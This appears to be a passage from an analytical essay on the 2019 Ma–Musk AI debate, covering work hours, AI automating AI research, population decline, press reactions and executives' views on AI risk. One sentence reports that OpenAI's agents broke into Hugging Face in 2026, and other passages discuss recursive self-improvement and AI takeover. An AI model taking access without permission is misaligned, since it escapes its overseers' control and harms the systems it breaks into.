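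The first two reasons don't fit together very well. For 200 years, people who lost work to machines mostly found other work because each machine took over only some tasks. If a machine can do every task, there is no other work to find. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which had plenty of work through a century of new machines until engines could do all of it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Electricity is a mixed example too, since electric light also made it easier to run factories at night.

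Ma set no date for the twelve-hour week, but he was talking about the next 20 to 30 years. So far, working hours in China and the United States show no sign of the change he expected. China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average week of company employees at about 46 hours in mid-2019 and about 49 in 2024. To fall from 46 hours to 12 in 30 years, the week would have to shrink by about 4.4% a year, which would have brought it to about 37 hours by 2024. American private-sector employees averaged a little over 34 hours in both 2019 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A steady fall to 12 hours over 30 years would have brought their week to about 28 hours by 2025. The two countries' figures aren't comparable with each other (the American one includes part-time jobs).

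The forecast for the 2040s could still prove right, but it resembles one from 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a hundred years. He was roughly right about how much richer people in industrial countries would become, but they took most of the gain as income rather than leisure.

Neither Ma nor Musk said who would be paid in a world with so little work, or how. At today's hourly wage, a Chinese employee who went from 49 hours a week to 12 would lose about three quarters of their pay, and would need an hourly wage about four times as high to keep the same income. Wages would take 29 years to rise that much if they grew by 5% a year, and 71 years if they grew by 2%. Ma's 12-hour week is therefore possible within his lifetime or his grandchildren's, provided that workers receive the gains and take all of them as free time.

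Wages can't solve the problem in Musk's version, because people whose jobs are pointless have no work that anyone would pay for. They would need to own some of the machines or receive money from someone who does. Shi (2019), in *Ma vs. Musk*, noted that Musk had recently endorsed Andrew Yang, an American presidential candidate who wanted to pay every adult a basic income. Musk didn't mention this in Shanghai. Shi also thought Ma was too optimistic about new jobs, because lorry drivers and cashiers in their forties and fifties would be very hard to retrain quickly enough.

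### The last job

Musk predicted that the last job to remain would probably be writing AI software, and that eventually "the AI will just write its own software". A few minutes later Ma said he didn't think there would be AI professionals in the future, and neither man noticed the disagreement. Ma may have meant that everyone would use AI, or that machines would do that job too.

By late 2026, AI was already doing part of what Musk had called the last job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

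Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Writing that code is part of writing AI software, the job Musk predicted would be the last left to people, so machines still do some of that job badly. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that agents do well.

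The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. That comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, though the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Yet OpenAI was still hiring, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

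People's estimates of the time AI saves them are not very reliable evidence. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data in which later models appear to speed programmers up.

The amount of code written is also a flawed measure of output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still calculates from several standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old,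 which is doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

METR's study of Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring how fast the models improve. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

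METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, and would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

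People draw very different conclusions from these figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that real work is much messier than benchmarks. Naam found that benchmark-based projections of the length of task AI can finish 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed and 41 times as long as Google's.

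Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust the dates, though it doesn't contradict the doubling of OpenAI's success rate in seven months. Musk was right that AI would start to write its own software, but he was probably wrong about the order in which jobs would be automated. AI companies are automating their own research while nurses, cooks and builders do their jobs much as they did in 2019. This is understandable in hindsight because a computer can test code in seconds, the job involves no manual work, and the people building AI know it better than any other job. If AI research becomes fully automatic, many other jobs may follow quickly, but writing AI software will have been one of the first to be automated.

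### What schools should teach

Ma said he worried more about education than about jobs. He argued that schools still prepared children for the industrial age by training them to remember and calculate, which computers do better. He wanted more painting, singing and dancing, and he asked every government to spend the next ten or twenty years on reform so that children could find jobs and make a living working twelve hours a week. This call for reform seems to conflict with his assurance that there would be enough jobs anyway.

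The arts have turned out to be poor protection against competition from machines. Since 2022 anyone has been able to generate a picture by typing a sentence, and tools that generate songs followed soon afterwards. A child who learns to paint learns more than how to produce pictures, and Ma may have had that in mind when he spoke of creativity. He also had a better reason, that the arts make people "live like humans", which doesn't depend on the job market. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night and works twelve hours a week has 100 waking hours left to fill.

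Musk called lectures "the worst" way to teach and recommended engineering, physics, art or work with people. Engineering and physics made sense if writing AI software was going to be the last job left for people, but they look less safe now that this work is among the first AI has affected. Work with people still looks like the safer choice.

### Fewer babies

The transcript gives the number of births a year as 1,800 and later as 80 million. Both are almost certainly slips for 18 million. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, and 18 million is 1,800 of those units.

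Ma said this was not enough babies, but his figure was out of date and understated the problem. It fits 2016, when births peaked at about 10 million above their 2025 level, according to NewsDay's *China's demographic alarms blare as births hit historic low*. The National Bureau of Statistics had announced a much lower number for 2018 before the debate. Caixin's *China’s Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026) reports the last two figures in the table, and the others come from the bureau's yearly announcements.

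| Year | Births in China (millions) | Share of Ma's 18 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.23 | 85% |
| 2019 | 14.65 | 81% |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 67% |
| 2021 | 10.62 | 59% |
| 2022 | 9.56 | 53% |
| 2023 | 9.02 | 50% |
| 2024 | 9.54 | 53% |
| 2025 | 7.92 | 44% |

The small rise in 2024 came in a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky for a child.

Ma predicted that China's population would fall faster and faster and bring the country "big trouble" within 20 years. The population was still growing then, but it has shrunk every year since 2022. CommBank's *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (2026) reports 11.31 million deaths in 2025, up from 10.93 million in 2024. After counting births, the population fell by 1.39 million in 2024 and 3.39 million in 2025.

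Ma said birth rates were falling because people who live longer and better don't want children. That is part of the reason, but Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) also points to the one-child policy, which Ma didn't mention. The policy left China with fewer potential mothers before the government dropped it in 2015. The government now offers parents cash, but this has had little effect so far.

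Musk said that if AI turns out benign, the biggest problem for the whole world in 20 years will be "population collapse". He thought this was easy to foresee because people take 20 years to grow up, so last year's births show what the world will look like by then.

The method works for the number of young adults. Apart from small losses to death and emigration, about 18 million Chinese will turn 20 in 2036 and fewer than 8 million in 2045, and no policy can change that now. But the method is of little use for predicting total population, which also depends on how long everyone else lives. If births stay constant, a population eventually settles at births per year multiplied by life expectancy. For China, 7.92 million births and a life expectancy of 79 give about 626 million people, less than half of today's 1.405 billion. For the world, the UN's 2024 estimates of 132 million births and 73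 years give about 9.6 billion, more than are alive now.

The UN's projections show the same contrast. Ford (2026), in *China*, cites a UN figure of as low as 800 million Chinese by 2100, and the central projection in the UN's 2024 edition is lower, at about 630 million. Losing 3.39 million people a year until then would leave about 1.15 billion, so both figures imply that the decline will speed up, as Ma expected. The same edition projects that the world's population will be over 9 billion in 2039, the year Musk had in mind, and will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. "Collapse" may prove a fair word for China or South Korea later this century, but it is wrong for the world by 2039. Musk's reply to people who suggest immigration, "From where?", also works only once every region is shrinking, and Africa's population is still growing fast.

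Musk's two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Governments worry about falling populations largely because too few workers will have to support too many pensioners. If AI is benign and makes jobs pointless, that worry mostly goes away. Musk may have cared more about the number of people than the number of workers, which would fit his wish to spread consciousness to Mars, but he didn't explain this in Shanghai. Ma's view is more consistent, because he expected machines to look after the old when there were too few young people to do so. But CommBank reports that ageing is already straining China's pension budgets, and machines don't pay pension contributions, so someone would still have to decide how to tax their owners.

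## Why the conversation was mocked

Chinese internet users mocked Ma's forecast of a twelve-hour work week because less than five months earlier he had called a 72-hour week a blessing. Foreign journalists mocked Musk more than Ma, mainly for the way he talked. A few critics thought neither man had made an argument.

### In the hall and in the press

Some people in the hall told Reuters they were disappointed because the two men had spoken on separate topics and said nothing new. According to *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old* (2019), a reprint of the Reuters report by South Africa's BusinessLIVE, Musk repeated himself and "Jack Ma was Jack Ma". Expectations had been high, and people had speculated that the two would discuss the trade war. Part of the disappointment was therefore about a subject that neither man could comfortably have raised on that stage.

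An AFP report in Taipei Times (2019) noted that both men "frequently pulled pained expressions and raised eyebrows". RADII (2019), a site about Chinese culture, said it wouldn't blame readers for skipping "48 minutes of shifty eyes, stilted speech and cringeworthy banter". The technology site Wccftech (2019) described an "awkward 45 minutes of stammering" that produced nothing of substance. It found this especially disappointing because both men had expressed more complex and interesting views before. That is certainly true of Ma, who left out most of his earlier warnings.

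Bloomberg's reporters thought Ma had won. They compared Musk to a Bond villain and wrote that Ma "came across as more reasonable than the erratic Musk", who trailed off several times. They quoted him wondering aloud about the pace of technological change: "Is that good or bad? I dunno." Five days after the debate, The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) called it a "strange, awkward, passive-aggressive bicker" and praised Ma's reply about Mars as perfectly delivered.

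The harshest review was Fair Observer's *Intelligence Is Not Wisdom* (2019), which called the result "beyond embarrassing" and blamed both men and a culture that assumes rich people must be worth listening to. Its main evidence was a Forbes report that gave the pair's combined net worth as over $56 billion and said they had "delved deep" into the benefits and consequences of AI.

The debate also received some praise. Pandaily's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma Debate AI at World AI Conference* described alternating monologues but also "some good insight" into how industry leaders were thinking. getAbstract's *Jack Ma and Elon Musk Hold Debate in Shanghai*, a summary of the video, rated it 7 and called the two men's views "honest and at times incisive". CGTN counted Musk among the highlights of the conference and mentioned no awkwardness, but a state broadcaster was unlikely to ridicule the opening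 of a state-backed event.

### 996 and the twelve-hour week

The Chinese technology industry calls its long working week 996, meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. In March 2019, Chinese programmers started a protest against it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They called the protest 996.ICU, because people who worked those hours could expect to end up in intensive care. It quickly became the most popular topic on the site, according to *Alibaba’s Jack Ma Again Endorses China’s ‘996’ Overtime Culture* (Chen, 2019).

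Ma joined in on 11 April, when Alibaba published remarks he had made to its staff. He said the company didn't need people who looked forward to a typical eight-hour office life, according to *China's Workers Are Protesting Tech's Deadly '996' Overtime Culture* (Chen, 2019). CNN's *Jack Ma endorses China's controversial 12 hours a day* (2019) quotes him calling 996 "a huge blessing" and asking how anyone could succeed without extra effort and time.

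He tried again that Sunday in a long post, but it did not calm anyone down. He now said that forcing people to work such hours was "inhumane" and that no company could do so, as Singh also noted in *What's Wrong with Jack Ma Calling 996 A 'Huge Blessing'* (2019). But he added that people who worked less "won't taste the happiness and rewards of hard work", and he held up the scientists who built China's missiles and satellites in the 1960s as a model.

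State media criticized 996 within days. The People's Daily wrote that compulsory 996 showed "the arrogance of business managers". Banyuetan, another state outlet, referred directly to Ma's post and said that equating 996 with hard work made no sense. Xinhua said that 996 was illegal, according to TechNode (2019). The law allowed an average week of 44 hours and at most 36 hours of overtime a month, while a 72-hour week means about 120 hours of overtime a month. Even with two hours a day for meals, employees would work nearly twice the permitted overtime.

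When Ma told Musk that people should work three days a week and four hours a day, many Chinese listeners remembered that he had called the "996" schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a blessing. The news portal ifeng collected some of the replies on Weibo, China's counterpart to Twitter. One user asked what had happened to the blessing. Another calculated that someone working twelve hours a week would spend the remaining time "drinking the north-west wind", a Chinese expression for going hungry. A third wrote that whatever rich people say is right.

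GeekWire, citing The Washington Post, reported that some Chinese observers found Ma's forecast of a short work week grimly ironic. One Weibo user pointed out that Ma had praised 996 in Chinese and the short week in English, and concluded that the long hours were for Chinese people and the short ones for foreigners. Ma spoke English in Shanghai, however, because he was talking with Musk.

ITPro wrote that Ma had contradicted himself, and Wccftech raised the possibility of hypocrisy. Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because in April Ma was advising ambitious people on how to succeed in 2019, while in August he was describing what machines might make possible in 20 or 30 years.

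But the people complaining had a stronger objection than inconsistency, because an Alibaba programmer who was 30 in 2019 would be 50 or 60 before Ma's short week arrived. The joke about the wind was also a clearer description of the pay problem than either speaker gave. Wccftech raised the pay problem too, and noted that Musk missed the chance to press Ma on it.

In April, a Weibo user had told Ma that if every company enforced 996, "no one will have children", since nobody would have time for them. In Shanghai, Ma explained China's falling births without mentioning working hours. None of the commentators seem to have made this even more awkward connection.

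Musk could have attracted similar criticism. CNN recalled that he had claimed to work up to 120 hours a week during Tesla's production delays and had written in November 2018 that "nobody ever changed the world on 40 hours a week". Chinese viewers probably didn't criticize him because he wasn't their boss, and because it was Ma who had promised them a life of karaoke and dance parties.

### How many people laughed

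Caixin republished Bloomberg's statement that the conversation "went viral on social media", but nobody seems to have measured what viewers thought of it. RADII wrote that "many" Weibo users noticed the awkwardness and gave two examples, one saying that Musk looked very nervous and the other that the two men were not on the same wavelength. The press quoted perhaps a dozen comments in all. These are a poor sample of viewers' opinions because journalists pick comments for being funny.

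Not all the reader comments were hostile. One reader on the ifeng page found Ma's view better and smarter, and another thought Ma had finally met someone who could out-boast him and get more done. One compared the debate to a contest between AI and a human. Another asked, presumably as a criticism, how these big shots had made so much money.

Fewer journalists judged the debate independently than the number of headlines suggests. BusinessLIVE put its "same old, same old" headline on a Reuters report. The Edge Singapore republished Bloomberg's story as *Debate between Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma leaves audience awestruck*, a headline that omits the word "dumbfounded", which follows "awestruck" in the text. Chen, who had covered Ma's defence of 996 in April, was one of the three reporters on the Bloomberg story and also wrote a much-shared complaint on Twitter that there was "absolute no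 dialogue here".

AI researchers paid the debate little attention in public, even though Musk had just said they were less intelligent than they thought. RADII reproduced a mild, possibly kind post by Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who reported "Lots of jokes (& thoughts about AI & living on Mars)". Synced's AI newsletter *Jack Ma and Elon Musk Debate AI in Shanghai* (2019) listed the debate first among the week's news and offered no opinion.

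Reactions from writers on AI safety are even harder to find. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people worried about advanced AI usually discuss such things at length, appear to have ignored the debate, as do the newsletters Import AI and ChinAI. A more likely reason than lack of interest in the subject is that researchers had heard Musk's case many times and Ma offered no new objection to it. Russell and LeCun were arguing publicly about dangerous machines within weeks.

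On this evidence, English-language technology journalists usually ridiculed the conversation, and many Weibo users did too. There isn't enough evidence to say that most viewers did.

People did remember the conversation. KrASIA's *Every company is an AI company, and AI is love?*, a newsletter item about a later WAIC, called it a "clumsy exchange" but also the conference's cultural high point, mostly because the later edition was so bland. In June 2023, a Facebook advertisement used footage doctored so that Ma and Musk seemed to be presenting "Quantum AI", software that supposedly made $1,500 in five hours from cryptocurrency. The advertisers evidently wanted two famous rich men on a stage and didn't care what they had been discussing. O'Rourke (2023), in *Facebook post repackages old video to hawk cryptocurrency promise*, rated the post false and found that its link led to a site called lollipoop.top.

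### Why it went badly

Wang Feng, whose post Wccftech reproduced, called the conversation the "World's strongest reminder" of why moderators exist and why somebody should pay them. The lack of a moderator is probably the best single explanation for the mockery. Ma had to both introduce the topics and argue about them, and he tended to get out of an argument by moving to the next topic.

The Next Web quotes a good example, in which Musk compared awareness of technology to a mostly flat map with a few very tall spires, and said that people who aren't on a spire can't see the shape of the whole. Ma replied that he never worries about things he can't solve, and proposed moving on to education. Musk's image was obscure, but he seems to have meant that only a few people knew how far AI had already got. A moderator could have asked him what those people knew, and the answer would have provided the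 evidence for urgency that his case lacked.

The conversation was liveliest when Ma asked Musk for an example of a machine smarter than people, and Musk asked Ma for an example of a task that people do better. This suggests that the rest of the conversation needed more follow-up questions. Even in this exchange, Ma avoided Musk's question and nobody made him answer it.

Bloomberg reported that Musk seemed "discombobulated at times" after a late flight across the Pacific. The flight may explain some of the pauses, but it doesn't explain much else, because he had made the same points in earlier interviews and still strayed from the question when The Economist interviewed him in 2026.

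Ma was speaking a second language, which probably hurt him most when he called machines clever and people smart. The two words mean nearly the same thing in English, so he seemed to be quibbling. But he has a degree in English and used to teach it, and critics found him the more polished speaker of the two. Speaking a second language also can't explain why he called something impossible without giving a reason.

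Musk's jokes were another reason for the mockery. The Next Web noted that he neither paused nor changed his expression when he made one, and that he once had to tell the audience it was okay to laugh. He joked that SpaceX has an Area 59, "eight better" than Area 51, the American air base that some people associate with aliens. The largely Chinese audience was listening in English. To follow the joke before Musk moved on to space colonisation, they would have needed to know about Area 51 and notice that 59 is eight more.

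Some lines became absurd only when people shortened them. RADII reproduced a post in which Ma tells Musk, "You can just climb up a step and be in Mars", and Musk replies that this isn't how it works. The post leaves out Ma's mention of the top of the building, and without it his grim joke makes no sense.

### What the critics said about the arguments

Fair Observer made the most serious charge, that Musk "didn't 'argue,' he simply affirmed", and that the whole event was a confrontation of personal beliefs. It rightly complained that he never defined "smart", "human" or "consciousness". Musk guaranteed that machines would surpass people, and Ma called control by machines impossible, but this wording only made their assertions more emphatic.

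But Musk also gave reasons, arguing from the progress of video games, from chess and Go, and from the slowness of human speech. These arguments have gaps that a critic could have pointed out, but Fair Observer doesn't discuss the arguments at all. Instead it attributes to Musk the belief that anything technically possible must be tried, and compares his plan for Mars to the reasoning of America's gun lobby. Musk's actual reason for the plan was that the chance to settle another planet might not last. The review also attributes the words "very pro-Earth" to Ma, while The Next Web and GeekWire both attribute them to Musk.

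Fair Observer did agree with Musk on one point, that technology is outpacing people's ability to understand it. Its review says he "is right, of course", and only asks him to explain what he means by understanding and why the lack of it is dangerous. That request was a better criticism of Musk's claim than anything Ma said in reply on stage.

The Next Web summarised Musk as saying that the Earth is doomed in "millions of years or something". That makes him easy to laugh at, but he had said that machines would surpass people soon and denied that he was giving up on the Earth. The article praises Ma's timing and his concern for people alive today, but never mentions his claim that people can't build anything smarter than themselves, which Musk disputed. Bloomberg's news story reports the claim but doesn't say whether it is true.

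Most of the critics who preferred Ma preferred his reasonable manner, and perhaps his priorities, neither of which bears on what machines can do. Musk was the more erratic speaker, but his view of machines' abilities has held up considerably better than Ma's, given the theorems that machines proved in 2026. People still do some whole jobs better than machines.

One critic defended Ma's conclusion. A Bloomberg Opinion column, which ThePrint republished in India as *Jack Ma could save us from Elon Musk’s AI dystopia*, argued that AI can take over only if people give it access to things like nuclear launch codes, major investment decisions and policymaking, and that people have a strong motive to keep control. The column compared the future Ma described to chess, where top players still earn good money playing one another even though computers would beat them all.

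This is a better argument than Ma's own because it doesn't depend on machines staying less intelligent than people. The column acknowledges that they might catch up. The argument supports Ma's belief that people will stay in charge, but not his reason for it.

The column's weak point is its assumption that "people" decide. An investment firm that lets a machine make its trades may beat one that doesn't, and the cautious firm must then do the same or close. The column cites genetic engineering as a case where the wish to keep control has worked so far. It mostly has, but nine months before the debate the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, in defiance of nearly everyone in his field. A system can also get access without anyone's permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

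The column's other example is the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a supercomputer nearly starts a nuclear war, then concludes that the only winning move is not to play. The column credits Ma with the same insight. But the computer in the film had access to the missiles because the military gave it control after too many officers had refused to turn their launch keys in a drill.

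## What it showed about Chinese and American executives

Ma was relaxed about AI and Musk was not, but other executives' comments at the time don't suggest that Chinese executives were generally confident about AI and American ones fearful. Most heads of large American technology companies who had commented on Musk's fears disagreed with him, and the heads of Baidu and Tencent, two of Alibaba's main rivals, talked more about the risks of AI than Ma did in Shanghai.

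### Where the "Western worry" came from

In one version of this reading, Ma told Musk that fear of AI is a Western worry. Nobody seems to have quoted him saying so, and he never mentions the West in Boreham and Ding's transcript. He even puts Musk on his own side when he contrasts college smartness with street smartness. AFP's report of the day, carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS (2019), connected the fear with scientists such as the British cosmologist Stephen Hawking rather than with any country.

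The most likely origin is a talk Ma gave on 16 May 2019 at Viva Technology, a technology conference in Paris, where he said, "I worry about the worries of Europe." Afrikan Heroes' *Jack Ma Feels Sorry For Countries That Use Laws To Muffle Innovation* adds, "Africa does not worry. Asia does not worry." His main complaint was about regulation. *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma* (2019), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes him as saying that everything Europeans do is "full with rules and laws". Alibaba's own account, Alizila's *At Viva Tech, Jack Ma Urges Using Tech for Good*, also presents his worry as being about laws written too early.

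AI did come up in Paris, but reports differ on what Ma said. According to VentureBeat (2019), he imitated a European crying that AI was going to "destroy a lot of things, human life!" In The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From Viva Technology 2019* (2019), the European says that AI is "going to destroy jobs". Ma was mocking something close to Musk's fear in the first version, but a much more ordinary fear in the second. In both, he then said that Alibaba used AI to catch thieves, an example he repeated in Shanghai.

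Ma did once treat fear of AI as a regional habit, but he attributed it to Europe and grouped the United States with China. Morris (2019), in *Rules and red tape holding back tech revolution, says Ma*, reported his view that Europe's attitude explained why it had fallen behind both countries in building large technology companies. At Davos that January, Ma had also called Europe "too anxious", but Caixin's report makes clear that he meant anxious about data and privacy. He said he preferred Africa, which "believes in technology". Someone who remembered these remarks and then watched Ma argue with an American in August could easily have merged the two. That is a guess, but it would explain why the phrase sounds so much like him.

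Ma wasn't speaking for his government on regulation either. In *At Davos, World Leaders Are Calling for Tech Regulation*, Zillman (2019) described China's vice-president urging countries to coordinate their oversight of technology, while Ma argued against putting regulation first.

### American executives before the debate

Musk's best-known opponent on AI was another American, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In July 2017 a viewer of Zuckerberg's live video asked him about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible", according to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*. He said that anyone who wants to slow AI down is arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Delaying those benefits would be a real loss, and his argument works well against slowing down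 medical software, but it doesn't address the systems that worried Musk, which would be far more capable than a driver or a doctor. Two days later Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, pointed out that Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies both depended on AI, Tesla for self-driving and Facebook for choosing what its users see. Relying on AI evidently didn't determine which side an executive took. Vanian also recalled Musk's example of how AI might do harm, in which a fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets on defence companies and starts a war. This is a crude version of the argument about badly chosen goals, which Musk left out in Shanghai.

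Two months after the quarrel, Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, both played down the danger in a joint interview. VentureBeat (2017) reported that Gates said the control problem was not imminent and that "this is a case where Elon and I disagree". He added that people should neither panic nor blithely ignore the problem. Nadella said that "control is a choice". His view is close to Ma's belief that people will stay in charge, but it is better because it makes the outcome depend on what engineers decide.

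Gates had sounded more like Musk a year and a half earlier. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016) quotes him sharing Musk and Hawking's concern about a few people controlling "a platform with extreme intelligence". The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about who controls the machine and the later one is about whether anyone does.

Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for ten years, was blunter. In May 2018, at the Paris conference where Ma would appear a year later, he called Musk "exactly wrong", according to MobileSyrup's *Eric Schmidt says AI is good for humanity, Elon Musk is wrong* (2018). Schmidt compared AI to the telephone, which was worth inventing even though criminals can misuse it. The comparison has the same weakness as Ma's remarks about toys and tools, because a telephone doesn't act on goals of its own.

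That spring, Jeff Bezos of Amazon said he did not believe AI could conquer people, and called fears of mass unemployment "unimaginative". CIO Dive notes that he did worry about autonomous weapons, as Musk did.

The American executive closest to Ma was probably Tim Cook, the head of Apple. In December 2017 he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a Chinese government event. According to the text Apple published, *Tim Cook's remarks at the 4th World Internet Conference* (Cook, 2017), he said that he did not worry about machines thinking like people, but did worry about "people thinking like machines". Ma expressed much the same feeling in Shanghai when he said that computers have chips and people have hearts. Axios' *Tim Cook discusses staying human in an AI world* (2018) shows Cook saying nearly the same thing to an American audience eleven months later, which suggests he was not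 just reassuring his hosts in China, where Apple makes and sells a great many phones.

Among the people running America's biggest technology companies in 2019, Musk was the exception in seeing AI as a threat to humanity. Sam Altman, who was running OpenAI by the time of the Shanghai debate, shared this view. He wrote on his blog in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But OpenAI was still small, and he and Musk had founded it partly because of this concern.

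### Chinese executives before the debate

In January 2018, Robin Li, the co-founder and head of the search company Baidu, told China Daily in response to Musk's and Hawking's warnings that people have the ability to make the world a safe place. That is roughly Ma's position, and if Li had said nothing else, it would be good evidence that Chinese executives were confident about AI.

But Li also repeatedly talked about rules. In an interview translated by the China Media Project (2018), he called security "the highest principle of AI". He was answering a question about user data, so he meant the security of people's lives, property and information more than protection from a machine revolt. In March 2019 he used his seat on China's national political advisory body to ask for government-led research into the ethics of AI, including "the new relationship between machines and humans", as quoted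 in China Daily's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019). Two months later, Ma told Europeans to stop worrying and legislating.

Baidu had by then become the first member from mainland China of the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had founded in 2016 to recommend good practice. A notice from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, on the importance of joining "the global discussion around the future of AI". In its announcement, the Partnership credited Baidu with making safety the first principle of its work on self-driving cars. Baidu left in 2020, so its membership is evidence of its attitude around the time of the debate but not of a lasting commitment.

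Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent (no relation to Jack Ma), sounded more concerned. At the first Shanghai conference in September 2018, he warned of "unprecedented challenges" (Xu, 2018, *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*). He also asked whether people would be able to know, control, use and rely on AI (Zhang, 2018, *Business leaders have their say on AI*).

The Tencent Research Institute turned his questions into four principles: AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The English initials sound like "ark", and the institute's dean compared the principles to Noah's ark. Much of the detail is milder than that comparison suggests, and availability, for instance, covers equal access and respect for human dignity. Still, a World Economic Forum article (2019) presented the principles as a way to prevent AI from going rogue and as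 a possible foundation for governing AI "in China and beyond".

Pony Ma also spoke at the opening ceremony on 29 August 2019, where Jack Ma met Musk. Ding reported in *Collaboration is the only way forward* that Pony Ma said the world had a "more urgent need for governance of AI". The audience in Shanghai therefore heard one Chinese billionaire ask for international control of AI and another say that AI was no threat, so neither view can represent Chinese executives as a group.

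Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China, expressed both confidence and fear about AI. In Paris that May he talked about productivity and machines taking over dull or dangerous tasks. Yet in January he had told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI would displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* also argues that the ability to love is what separates people from machines. Ma made the same point in his closing argument about AI in Shanghai. Lee was born in Taiwan, studied in the United States and worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google before he became an investor in Beijing, so it is hard to say which country's confidence or fear he represented.

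On 25 May 2019, nine days after Ma mocked Europe's worries, a group of Chinese institutions released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which encourage "continuous research on the potential risks" of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and ask countries to avoid a "malicious AI race". Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the bodies behind the principles. Alibaba had therefore indirectly supported research into a danger that Ma, its chairman, would call impossible three months later.

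Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent supported the principles only indirectly, through the league that endorsed them. The other main supporters were universities and research institutes, and the lead drafter was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Around the same time, a second industry alliance whose leading members included the same three companies drafted a pledge of good conduct. But that alliance had grown out of an initiative by institutions under a government ministry, and New America's *Translation* warns that it was unclear whether all the members would sign. Documents like these are better evidence of what Chinese companies were willing to be associated with than of what their executives believed.

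### Business and political motives

Shi observed the day after the debate that each man's opinions suited his interests. Ma had opened by renaming AI "Alibaba Intelligence". Alibaba used AI heavily in its shops and sold it through its cloud business. Ant Financial wanted to use AI to decide who should get a loan, although Shi mentions reports that the system had not been smart enough. Musk's Neuralink had asked American regulators that July for permission to test its brain implant on people, who would seem to need the implant more if AI sounded alarming.

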